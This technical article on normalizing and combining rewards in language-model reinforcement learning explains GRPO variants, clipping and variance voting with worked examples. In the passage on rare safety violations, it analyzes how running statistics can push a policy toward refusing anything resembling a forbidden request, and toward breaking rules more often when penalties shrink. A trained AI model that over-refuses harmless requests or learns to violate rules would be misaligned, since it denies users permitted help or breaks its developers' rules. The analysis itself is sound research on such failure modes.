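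Experiments with the scale of the training signal have mostly found small effects. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) divided rewards by a running standard deviation while training a 7-billion-parameter model and found that training followed the same pattern without this step. *Magistral* (2025), a report from the company Mistral, compared normalizing advantages within each minibatch (a part of a batch), normalizing them within each prompt, and leaving them unnormalized. It found no significant differences in test performance or the growth of response length.

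An exception is when almost all rewards are the same. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), easy training problems caused the SD to drop quickly, and dividing by it made the updates too large. Only subtracting the mean was more stable and worked better.

### The members of a sum

When a developer standardizes two rewards and then adds them with weights w1 and w2, the policy maximizes

(w1/SD1) × r1 + (w2/SD2) × r2

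plus a constant. Like any change of units in a sum, dividing by the SDs can change which response wins, and no adjustment of β can undo that.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines three rewards, which score human preference, faithfulness to the prompt and compliance with constraints. It first standardizes each reward separately, using the mean and SD of the current batch, so that none dominates merely because its numbers are larger.

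*FLOORA* (2026) trains a language model to draw floor plans. Its reward adds the score of a reward model fitted to architects' rankings to automatic checks that score between 0 and 1. When the reward model's score was added without rescaling, it grew far larger than the checks, and the floor plans did substantially worse on geometry and functional requirements. The paper therefore replaces the score R with tanh(R/α), which always lies between −1 and 1. Any α from 1 to 4 worked well across three training seeds, but an α of 10 made the floor plans worse on both kinds of check.

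The result for 10 is likely due to delayed saturation. A larger α makes each point of R count for less at first, but it also lets the reward keep rising at higher values of R. Raising R from 2 to 10 adds 0.56 to the reward with an α of 10, but only 0.04 with an α of 1, where the policy gains more by satisfying the checks.

Even a small change to a normalizer can affect training results. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) trained a model to write solvers for optimization problems and changed only an estimate inside the reward's normalizing term. The original estimated the benefit from interactions between items by multiplying an average interaction by the greatest possible number of pairs. The alternative added up the largest possible interactions. With the alternative, the pass rate fell from 97.8 to 70.4 percent and became much less predictable, with a spread of 24 points across three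 seeds.

### Where the standard deviation comes from

The SDs determine how much a point of one reward counts relative to a point of another, so the main decision in broad normalization is which responses to measure them on. Suppose a safety model's scores have an SD of 2 on preference data that includes many harmful responses, 1 on samples from the reference policy, and 0.25 on samples from a policy that has learned to be safe. One point of safety then becomes 0.5, 1 or 4 standardized units, even though the model gives each response the same score as before.

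Preference data is convenient because the developer already has it, but the spread of its scores depends on the choice of prompts and on which models wrote the responses. Adding a thousand attempts to elicit harmful answers could raise the SD of the safety scores and so reduce the weight of safety in the combined reward.

Samples from the reference policy show how the model behaves before training and provide a fixed baseline for measuring progress. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the mean and standard deviation of rewards for the reference policy's responses to each prompt, and keeps these values fixed when correcting trained models' rewards for length. If it standardized each trained model's rewards using that model's own responses, every model's average would be zero.

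*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes standardizing rewards over a batch from the current policy. This keeps the size of the training signal steady as the policy changes, but it also makes the relative weights of the rewards depend on the policy's behavior.

Frozen statistics from the reference policy resemble the fixed prior that *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* recommends, and running statistics resemble updated credences. But shifting units are a greater concern for a policy than for a person, because a policy changes the statistics by its own behavior, while a person's credences change because she learns what choices she will face.

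The part of a response that the statistics describe can also matter. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) assigns a reward to each segment of a few words instead of to the whole response. Typical rewards differ between the beginning and the end of a response, so the paper fits the mean and SD as functions of the segment's position, using a calibration set such as the preference data. The table shows results for a 3.8-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

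| Normalization of segment rewards | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.64% | 29.9% |
| One mean and SD for all segments | 17.34% | 31.3% |
| Mean and SD of final segments | 20.30% | 29.2% |
| Mean and SD by position | 31.05% | 34.0% |

Normalizing with a single mean and SD did about as well as not normalizing. Both did worse on AlpacaEval than an ordinary reward for the whole response, which reached 27.05 percent. Dividing by one SD only changes the effective KL coefficient. Subtracting one mean from every segment takes more total reward from responses with more segments, but that evidently didn't help.

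### A violation that becomes rare

The difference between running and frozen statistics is clearest for a rare event. Suppose a safety flag gives −1 to a response that breaks a rule and 0 to any other. If a fraction p of responses break it, the SD is the square root of p(1 − p). A violation therefore lowers the standardized score by 1 divided by that SD. The table compares a running SD, an SD frozen when the rate was 1 percent, and a running SD with standardized scores cut off at −5 and 5.

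| Violation rate | Running SD | Cost, running | Cost, frozen at 1% | Cost, running with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 3.3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.032 | 32 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.010 | 100 | 10 | 5.0 |

With running statistics, the penalty per violation grows tenfold as a policy reduces its violation rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. If the developer adds the flag to a standardized helpfulness score with equal weight, a violation at the lower rate reduces the total as much as a 100-SD drop in helpfulness. A response with a 2 percent chance of triggering the flag loses 2 units on average, enough to outweigh most differences in helpfulness. This strongly rewards refusing anything that resembles a forbidden request. If the flag comes from an imperfect classifier, false alarms make up a growing share of the flags as real violations become rarer,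 so the largest penalties increasingly fall on harmless responses.

Running statistics can also shrink the penalty for a common violation. Suppose that breaking the rule gains 5 units of helpfulness. A policy that breaks it 1 percent of the time receives a penalty of 10 units per violation and learns to stop. A policy that starts at 20 percent receives a penalty of only 2.5, so it learns to break the rule more often, and the penalty falls to 2 as the rate approaches one half. The penalty equals the gain at a rate of about 4 percent, and policies that start above that rate learn to violate more. Freezing the SD at the starting rate would not stop the second policy, because the penalty would stay at 2.5. The developer would have to set the weight by judging how bad a violation is.

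Statistics recomputed for each batch have a further problem with rare events. *REINFORCE++* argues that with 1,024 or more responses in a batch, the mean and SD settle to stable constants. This is reasonable for ordinary scores, but at a violation rate of 0.01 percent, about 90 percent of such batches contain no violation. When a batch of 1,024 does contain one, its SD is 0.031 and the violation lowers the rescaled reward by 32 units, regardless of how rare violations are overall.

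Frozen statistics fail if the sample contains no violations, because the SD is then zero. Code usually adds a tiny number to the SD to avoid dividing by zero. The PPO code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, adds 0.00000001. With a frozen SD of zero, the first violation during training would then lower the reward by 100 million units.

A similar drift happens when a developer adds the rewards first and standardizes the total. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) rewards correct answers and subtracts up to α for length. If every answer to a prompt is correct, the rewards differ only because of length. With rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the SD is α/√12, so after standardizing, the shortest answer gets 1.73 and the longest −1.73, however small α is. In the paper's test, answers quickly became shorter and accuracy fell sharply. *The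 Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) derives the same effect for agents that fail every attempt at a task. As long as a small auxiliary reward supplies nearly all the remaining variation, reducing its weight does not change the update. Both papers standardize within a task or prompt, but the arithmetic is the same for a whole batch once the main reward stops varying.

Running statistics are useful when a reward's scale carries no information, or when a rare event would otherwise have too little influence on training. Frozen statistics are better when a violation should carry the same penalty however often it happens, as is usually intended for safety rules. Ziegler and colleagues combined advantages of both by recomputing the mean and variance after retraining the reward model, but always on samples from the reference policy. The normalization therefore corrected for changes in the reward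 model's scale without being affected by changes in the policy.

### Clipping

Many implementations also cut off extreme scores. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* gives the formula

reward = clip((r − mean) / SD, −δ, δ)

which replaces anything above δ with δ and anything below −δ with −δ. In an ensemble, this limits how far one exploited model can raise the average. If one of five models scores a response 20 SDs above its mean and the others score it at 0, the average is 4. Clipping each score at 5 before averaging reduces it to 1.

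Clipping also limits the penalty for rare violations, as the last column of the earlier table shows. With a cutoff of 5, the penalty per violation is nearly the same for any violation rate below about 4 percent. The cutoff determines the penalty in that range, so a developer who chooses it only for stability is also making a decision about safety.

A tight cutoff discards most of the information in the scores. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* tried a δ of 0.3, among other values. If scores are normally distributed, about 76 percent of them lie beyond that cutoff, so the reward mostly reflects whether a response is above or below average. Training was stable for a while, but the metrics that the paper treats as warning signs, such as KL divergence, kept rising, which suggests that the policy would eventually have collapsed into repetitive patterns. Looser cutoffs gave higher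 rewards later in training, though not necessarily better human ratings. The paper recommends a loose cutoff together with other limits on the policy.

Christiano and colleagues clipped the true Atari rewards to between −1 and 1, so a model trained to predict them effectively had to predict only their sign. They considered clipping unsuitable for the robot tasks, where the relative sizes of rewards matter for learning.

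### Pooling different prompts

Training doesn't determine the constant added to a model's rewards on each prompt. Variation in this constant between prompts inflates an SD pooled over all prompts, which can reduce the model's influence. Suppose two models both have an SD of 1 within each prompt, but the first also has arbitrary offsets with an SD of 2 between prompts. Its pooled SD is √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24, so after standardizing, its reward differences between responses to the same prompt count for less than half as much as the second model's.

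Some developers standardize rewards within groups of similar prompts. *LexLattice* (2026), which trains a multilingual summarizer, keeps a running reward mean and standard deviation for each language because typical reward levels differ between languages. *ReCal* (2026) normalizes advantages within each dataset so that datasets with widely varying rewards do not dominate. Both methods remove differences between groups but not between prompts in the same group.

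*TRiMS* (2026) instead subtracts each prompt's mean reward and divides by the SD of the whole batch. This removes each prompt's offset from the numerator, but the offsets still inflate the SD. That isn't a problem in the paper, because its right-or-wrong rewards have no arbitrary offset.

Differences in difficulty can also obscure differences between responses. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) trained a model to rewrite search queries and documents. With normalization over the whole batch, an answer could get a high advantage just because its query was easy, and training had almost no benefit. For one type of search, the trained model did worse than an untrained Qwen2.5-7B. Centering the rewards within each group, without dividing by the group's SD, worked best.

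## Rescaling within each prompt

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a 2024 algorithm that computes the zero and unit of the reward separately for each prompt. In the philosophers' terms, this is a narrow normalization. With one reward, it only affects how much each prompt counts in training. With several, it can also change which response ranks highest if the developer rescales the rewards before adding them.

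### GRPO with one reward

The policy first writes a group of responses to the same prompt, typically between 4 and 16, and the reward function scores each of them. GRPO then turns the scores into advantages:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group SD

If four responses score 4, 2, 2 and 0, the mean is 2 and the SD is 1.41, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. The update maximizes the average of each token's advantage times the ratio of its new probability to its old one, which makes tokens in above-average responses more likely and tokens in below-average responses less likely. Once a change takes the ratio outside a narrow band around 1, moving it further no longer increases the objective. Many versions also include a KL penalty. GRPO saves memory by using the group mean in place of PPO's value model, a second network that predicts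 how well a response will score.

Adding a constant to all the rewards on a prompt, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the advantages. The arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores therefore has no effect here.

Dividing by the SD cannot reorder the responses to a prompt, but it changes how strongly the policy learns from different prompts. Suppose 16 answers to a question each score 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 8 are right, the SD is 0.5, and a right answer's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by 2. If only one is right, or only one is wrong, the SD is 0.24 and the gap is 4.1. Very hard and very easy questions therefore get a larger gap for the same difference in reward. The variant Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the SD, so the gap is always 1. According to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), Dr. GRPO was meant to reduce this bias from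 question difficulty, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also omits the division. For a single reward the choice may matter little, since Mistral's *Magistral* report found no significant differences between such options.

### Adding the rewards first

The usual way to apply GRPO to several rewards is to add them, with or without weights, and standardize the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how closely the resulting advantage follows each reward. For a very large group, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

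(variance of r_i + covariances of r_i with the other rewards) / (SD of r_i × SD of the total)

If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between r_i and the total is the SD of r_i divided by the SD of the total. For example, if two uncorrelated rewards have SDs of 1 and 5, their total has an SD of √26, or about 5.1, and their correlations with it are 0.20 and 0.98. The policy then learns almost entirely from the second reward, even if its larger spread is an accident of training.

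This happened when Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other readability, and the readability scores varied more. With GRPO, a Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model answered in simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability.

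### Standardizing each reward separately

MO-GRPO, the method that Ichihara and colleagues propose, standardizes each reward within the group and then adds the results:

advantage = sum over i of (r_i − group mean of r_i) / (group SD of r_i)

Their second theorem gives the correlation between reward i and this new advantage, again for a very large group:

(1 + Z_i) / √(K + Y)

K is the number of rewards, Z_i is the sum of reward i's correlations with the others, and Y is the sum of all the correlations between different rewards, with each pair counted twice. If the rewards are uncorrelated, Z_i and Y are zero and every reward has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two rewards and 0.5 for four. Each standardized reward has a variance of 1, so the sum of K uncorrelated ones has a variance of K and an SD of √K.

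This is a form of equal say. MO-GRPO uses variance normalization, the method that *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* favors, but in the narrow version, which the article rejects. However, correlated rewards do not get equal influence. If two of three rewards are copies of each other and the third is independent, each copy has a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, and the third has a correlation of 0.45. A developer who adds a second, nearly identical helpfulness score therefore reduces the influence of safety. The developer can halve the weight of each copy, just as someone unsure between two versions of one moral theory would divide her credence between them.

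Ichihara and colleagues also prove that changing the zero or unit of any reward does not affect how MO-GRPO ranks responses. Neither GRPO nor Dr. GRPO has this property when the rewards are added first.

The simplest test of MO-GRPO was a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among 50 actions of unknown value. Three reward functions returned the action's true value plus noise, with noise standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second also subtracted a tenth of the first. MO-GRPO found good actions faster than GRPO or Dr. GRPO. But the test favors scaling each reward separately, because the reward with the largest spread was mostly noise. When all 50 actions are equally likely, the raw sum of the rewards has an expected correlation of about 0.31 with the true values, compared with about 0.91 for the sum of the standardized rewards. The three functions also estimated the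 same quantity, so shrinking the noisiest one lost nothing.

The translation experiments are closer to the usual case, in which rewards measure different qualities. GPT-4o-mini judged each trained model's translations against those of the model before training. The table shows how often the trained model won on English-to-Japanese translation.

| Starting model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
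| Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |

MO-GRPO also won most often on English-to-Chinese translation, but the size of the improvement is hard to interpret. The Qwen model won 88.8 percent of comparisons, although its accuracy score stayed at 0.67 and its readability score rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. The two rewards barely reflected whatever the judge liked about the new translations.

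### GDPO

A few months later, in January 2026, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA arrived at almost the same method, which they call GDPO. It standardizes each reward within the group, multiplies the results by weights and adds them:

A = w1 × A1 + ... + wn × An

GDPO then standardizes these sums over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. The sums already average zero within each group, so this step only rescales them all by the same factor.

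Liu and colleagues argue that adding the rewards before rescaling them loses information. Their example has two responses, each given two rewards that are either 0 or 1. The table shows the advantages of the worse and the better response before GDPO's batch step.

| Total rewards | GRPO | GRPO without SD | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −1, 1 | −1.4142, 1.4142 |
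| 1 and 2 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |

The value 0.7071 comes from computing the SD with a divisor of one less than the group size. Dividing by the group size would give 1. A response that earns both rewards while the other earns neither should produce a stronger signal than one that earns a single extra reward. GDPO gives it a stronger signal, and so does GRPO without the SD. Liu and colleagues count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce and find that GDPO's lead grows with the number of responses or rewards.

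A larger count does not show that the distinctions are the right ones. One of the paper's examples is also wrong. Three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO's advantages would not be zero, but they are, because the two rewards are exact opposites and their standardized values cancel when added with equal weights.

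Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, extend the argument to continuous rewards. They train image-captioning models on scores for correctness, completeness and language quality, and prove that GRPO cannot distinguish between captions with the same total. Any method that reduces several continuous scores to one number treats some different combinations alike. This is not a fault if the developer chose the weights deliberately, because captions with the same weighted total are then equally good by the developer's own standard. The stronger reason for separate scaling, given by Ichihara and colleagues, is that differences in spread between rewards may be accidental.

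### What the GDPO experiments found

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. They used a reward of 0 or 1 for the format and a reward between −3 and 3 for how well the model's tool calls matched the correct ones. The models generated four responses to each prompt. The table gives averages over five runs for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
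|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without SD | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

The 3-billion-parameter model showed smaller gains over GRPO, of 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

Without division by the SD, the model never learned the format. GRPO with and without the division adds the same rewards with the same weights, so both versions rank the responses to a prompt identically, and the difference must come from how much each prompt contributes to the update. When all four responses have the same correctness score, only format varies. GRPO scales that variation up to the same size as on other prompts, so the model learns the format from these prompts. Without the division, such a prompt produces a small update compared with one where correctness varies by several points. This is probably why removing the SD failed here, although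 it seems harmless with one reward.

For mathematics, one reward was 1 if the final answer was correct, and the other was 1 if the response was at most 4,000 tokens long. Otherwise, each was 0. The table shows results on problems from AIME, a hard high-school competition. "Too long" is the share of responses over 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Accuracy: untrained, GRPO, GDPO | Too long: untrained, GRPO, GDPO |
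|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 23.1%, 29.4% | 91.5%, 10.8%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 50.2%, 53.1% | 85.6%, 2.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 54.6%, 56.9% | 71.3%, 2.5%, 0.1% |

GDPO kept more responses within the length limit than GRPO did for all three models on all five mathematics benchmarks. Its effect on accuracy was less consistent. GDPO was more accurate than GRPO on every benchmark for the smallest model, on three of five for the 7-billion-parameter model, and on two for Qwen3, with one tie. On AIME, no trained model matched its accuracy before training, so the length limit lowered accuracy there, though by less under GDPO than under GRPO.

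Changing the weights had less effect than a developer would expect. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often responses were too long, under either method. Responses went over the limit clearly more often only when the weight was 0.25. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness. They get more predictable results by giving the length reward only for correct answers.

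For programming, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model with two rewards, one for the share of tests passed and one for length. GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. When they added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods passed about the same number of tests, but GDPO's code had fewer bugs and its responses exceeded the length limit less often.

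Most of these rewards come from fixed checks, but *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used separate scaling to combine a learned reward with a checklist. The paper trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on PickScore, a Bradley-Terry model of which images people prefer, and on a checklist score, the share of a prompt's requirements that the image meets. Training on PickScore alone lowered the checklist score by 1.1 percent. Training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by 6.8 percent but lowered PickScore by 2.5 percent. Training on both with GDPO raised the checklist score by 10.5 percent and PickScore by 3.5 percent. Since the checklist score rose more than it did with the checklist alone, PickScore evidently helped the model learn to follow prompts.

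### When separate scaling changes the weights

*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a report from Alibaba on an agent that operates phones, objects that separate scaling changes the weights the developer chose and can reorder responses. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a correct format earns 0.6. Of 16 responses to a prompt, 8 are correct, and only one response, a correct one, has a bad format. That response earns 1 point, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.6. Separate scaling divides each weight by the standard deviation of its score across the 16 responses, so correctness is now worth 1/0.5 = 2 and format 0.6/0.24 = 2.5. The badly formatted correct answer then ranks below all the wrong ones. If half the responses had a bad format, correctness would again be worth more than format.

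The rarer a failure is within a group, the larger its penalty. The same happens with running statistics over a batch, but here the size of the group limits the penalty. One violation among 16 responses carries a penalty of 4.1 standardized units, compared with 32 for one in a batch of 1,024.

*Qwen-Planner-Agent* therefore keeps the weighted sum and changes the divisor. Its agent earns 1 for completing a task, minus a small penalty for wasted effort. When every attempt succeeds, ordinary GRPO enlarges this penalty to full size, like the length penalty in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*. To prevent this, the report sets a floor under the divisor:

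advantage = (R − group mean) / max(group SD, √(p(1 − p)))

R is the total reward and p is the success rate above which the agent starts to optimize for efficiency. The floor applies only to groups with a success rate of at least p. If p is 0.8, the floor is 0.4. If every attempt in a group succeeds and the total reward has an SD of 0.02, the advantages then have an SD of 0.05 instead of 1.

In a test with a 27-billion-parameter model, the full training method matched ordinary reinforcement learning in accuracy and used 32.5 percent fewer output tokens. Without the floor, responses became even shorter, but accuracy stayed lower. The test supports the floor as a fix for ordinary GRPO, but it did not compare the floor with GDPO.

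### Keeping the sum and changing the divisor

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, do the reverse of equalizing. They standardize each reward separately, then give it a weight proportional to its SD, on the grounds that a reward with more variance carries a stronger learning signal. Multiplying a standardized reward by its SD undoes the standardization, so the method simplifies to

advantage = (weighted sum of rewards − its group mean) / (weighted sum of their SDs)

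Within a prompt, DVAO therefore ranks responses in the same order as GRPO, so any gain over GRPO must come from the size of the updates. DVAO's divisor is always at least as large as GRPO's, and the two are equal only when all the rewards are perfectly correlated.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the weighted sum, but divides it by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. The table shows the divisors for two equally weighted rewards with SDs of 1 and 5.

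| Method | Correlation −0.9 | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4.12 | 5.10 | 5.92 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DVAO | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.45 | 1.41 | 1.95 |

CorrGRPO makes the updates more than four times as large when the rewards conflict as when they agree, whereas DVAO does not account for the correlation. CorrGRPO's divisor has no unit, so doubling every reward doubles the advantages, as with Dr. GRPO. None of the four methods in the table gives the two rewards equal influence, because the reward with an SD of 5 still dominates the sum.

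Jiang and colleagues tested their method on mathematics, giving equal weight to the same two kinds of reward that Liu and colleagues used. The table shows averages over five benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: accuracy, within limit | Qwen3-8B: accuracy, within limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, then standardize | 38.99%, 96.39% | 46.26%, 98.71% |
| Standardize separately | 38.75%, 96.23% | 45.42%, 98.84% |
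| GDPO | 13.41%, 97.81% | 14.69%, 99.99% |
| DVAO | 42.19%, 99.91% | 47.49%, 99.92% |

GDPO's accuracy collapsed, but separate scaling without the batch step did about as well as adding first, so the batch step is the likely cause. If 90 percent of prompts show no differences between responses, the SD over the batch falls to about a third and the advantages on the remaining prompts about triple. Liu and colleagues may have avoided this problem because their sampling left out mathematics problems with uniform results. The batch step isn't always harmful. In Jiang and colleagues' tool-calling test with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 60.1 percent with it and 44.3 percent without it.

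Hu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5-Coder models to program using seven rewards. On average over four benchmarks, CorrGRPO scored 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO. GDPO was level with GRPO for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. These results give little reason to expect GDPO to beat GRPO in general.

Whether a reward with a large spread should get more weight depends on what causes the spread. In the bandit test, the cause was noise, and dividing out the spread helped. Jiang and colleagues concede that their method would give extra weight to a badly designed reward whose variance is mostly noise. If the rewards are fixed checks with deliberate weights, summing them without scaling each one separately preserves the developer's choice. With learned reward models whose units nobody chose, the developer may not have decided on any weighting, and separate scaling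 at least prevents those units from setting the weights by accident.

### Hidden differences in stakes

The main philosophical objection to narrow normalization is that it ignores how much is at stake in a decision under each theory. The same problem can arise with a helpfulness model H and a safety model S. On a request for a bread recipe, H scores response A 3 points above B, and S scores B 0.01 points above A. On a question about an overdose, H scores A 1 point above B, and S scores B 4 points above A. The table compares scaling each prompt separately with using a single unit for each model, the square root of its average variance within these two prompts.

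| Prompt | Separate scaling per prompt | One unit per model |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Tie | A wins by 2.68 |
| Overdose | Tie | B wins by 1.93 |

With separate scaling, a difference of 0.01 in safety cancels a difference of 3 in helpfulness, and the policy learns nothing from either prompt. Exact ties would be rare in larger groups, but S would still have as much influence on the recipe prompt as on the overdose prompt.

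The problem is worse for learned rewards than for fixed checks. A format check gives the same score to every correctly formatted response, so it adds nothing to the advantages when all responses pass. A safety model will still give slightly different scores to six equally safe bread recipes, and dividing by their tiny SD makes that noise as large as any other reward's signal. A floor under each reward's SD would limit this, as the floor in *Qwen-Planner-Agent* does for the total.

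*ReCal*, a method for training a model to route questions to other models, first scales each reward separately. It then multiplies all the advantages on a prompt by the spread of the total reward there, relative to the average spread in the batch and within set limits. This partly restores the differences in stakes between prompts, because those with a larger spread count for more. But the factor is the same for every reward on a prompt, so it cannot give safety more influence relative to the other rewards on the overdose question than on the recipe, and both ties in the example would remain.

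### Cycles

The other objection is that narrow normalization can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. With two responses per group, scaling each reward separately gives the better response +0.7071 and the worse one −0.7071, however large the gap between them, so each reward becomes a vote. Suppose three rewards score three responses as follows.

| Response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
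| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

When the policy samples A and B, A scores higher on rewards 1 and 3 and B only on reward 2, so A's advantage is 0.7071 + 0.7071 − 0.7071 = 0.7071. Similarly, B beats C on rewards 1 and 2, and C beats A on rewards 2 and 3. This cycle is Condorcet's paradox of majority voting. Raising A's score on reward 1 from 2 to 10 would give A by far the highest total, but A would still lose to C.

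*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* uses a cycle of this kind to prove that every narrow method in its class has the problem. The proof works because all these methods reduce to a weighted vote when there are two options. The paper's example gives the three theories credences of 40, 30 and 30 percent. The cycle still occurs with unequal weights as long as each is below one half, because any two rewards then outweigh the third.

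A policy gives each response a single probability, and a cycle of preferences can keep those probabilities from settling. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the policy currently writes A 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent. A's average advantage is 0.7071 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.07. By the same calculation, B's is −0.21 and C's is 0.14, so training makes B rarer and C more common. Once C is more common than B, A's average advantage becomes negative. Once C is also more common than A, B's becomes positive. With small updates, the probabilities cycle around one third each.

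Larger groups do not remove the effect. In a very large group with the same shares, the advantages are 0.12 for A, −0.29 for B and 0.14 for C, even though all three responses have a total reward of 3. The SD of each reward depends on which responses the policy writes, so the units shift as the policy changes. The cycles arise because the units are recomputed for each group. If the developer instead fixed each reward's unit for the prompt in advance, for instance from samples of the reference policy, the sum would be an ordinary reward and could not produce a cycle. The loss of stakes would remain, because the units would still differ between prompts.

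Several things limit how much cycles matter in practice. Responses to different prompts are never compared, so a cycle requires the same alternatives to recur on one prompt, or the same styles, such as cautious, thorough and brief, to recur across many. A KL penalty should dampen the circling. With two responses per group, a cycle needs at least three rewards, because with only two, a response wins only if it scores higher on both or on the more heavily weighted one. If three equally weighted rewards ranked three responses at random, a cycle would occur in 1 case out of 18.

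The loss of stakes is the more serious objection for training because it can affect any prompt and can occur with only two rewards. A developer can avoid both problems by dividing each reward by its average spread within prompts, measured once on the reference policy's responses and used for every prompt.

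## Variance voting tested in reinforcement learning

Ecoffet and Lehman applied the philosophical argument for variance voting to agents that act step by step. They also use an average spread within decisions as their unit. Their agent has a fixed credence in each of several moral theories, and its designer might set these credences directly or take them from a survey. Each theory assigns a choice-worthiness to every action in every situation. When they added up these numbers, weighted by credence, multiplying a deontological theory's numbers by ten changed the agent's decisions, even though the theory's rankings stayed the same.

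### The variance of what?

Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty often treat an option as a whole possible world. A reinforcement learning agent picks small actions, such as moving one tile to the left, and most of these do no good or harm by themselves. A step toward a railway switch matters morally because of where the trolley goes afterwards, so normalizing the choice-worthiness of single steps would miss most of the consequences that matter.

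Ecoffet and Lehman therefore normalize Q-values. Q_i(s,a) is the total choice-worthiness, by theory i's standard, that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its actual policy, which is a compromise between the theories. The variance of a theory is

σ_i² = average over visited states s of [(1/k) × sum over actions a of (Q_i(s,a) − μ_i(s))²]

Here k is the number of actions and μ_i(s) is the theory's mean Q-value in that state. The variance is taken across the actions in one state, then averaged over the states the agent encounters. In each state, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

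sum over i of C_i × (Q_i(s,a) − μ_i(s)) / √(σ_i² + ε)

C_i is the credence in theory i, and ε, set to one millionth, prevents division by zero when a theory is indifferent everywhere. Each theory's unit is the same in every state, so a theory has more influence in states where its Q-values are far apart than in states where they are close together.

### Why ordinary Q-learning misleads

Learning algorithms of this kind move each Q-value toward a target after every step. In ordinary Q-learning, the target is

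W_i(s,a,s') + γ × (highest Q_i(s',a') over all actions a')

W_i is the choice-worthiness of the step just taken, s' is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Using the highest value assumes that the next action will be the best one under theory i, but the action taken may be one that a different theory favors. Multi-agent researchers call this error the illusion of control.

In one test environment, the agent can stop a trolley by pushing a large man onto the tracks, but it must first lie to a guard who protects him. Under utilitarianism the lie doesn't matter, while under deontology it is bad and the push is much worse. Q-learning overestimates the utilitarian value of lying because it assumes that the push will follow. The agent therefore lies, but deontology prevails at the next step and prevents the push, so the agent ends up lying without any benefit, an outcome that neither theory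 favors.

Variance-SARSA, the algorithm that Ecoffet and Lehman propose, replaces the target with

y_i = W_i(s,a,s') + γ_i × Q_i(s',a')

where a' is the action the agent actually takes next, usually the winner of the vote. With this target, the agent lied without pushing only in rare cases, which they attribute to slight instability in training.

### Nash voting

The rival method gives every theory the same budget of votes for an episode. At each step, a theory can cast votes of any size for or against each action. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory, takes the action with the highest total and deducts the cost of each theory's votes from its budget. Ecoffet and Lehman trained a separate network to vote on behalf of each theory, and each network competed to maximize its own theory's choice-worthiness. The training aims at a Nash equilibrium, in which no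 voter could do better by changing only its own strategy.

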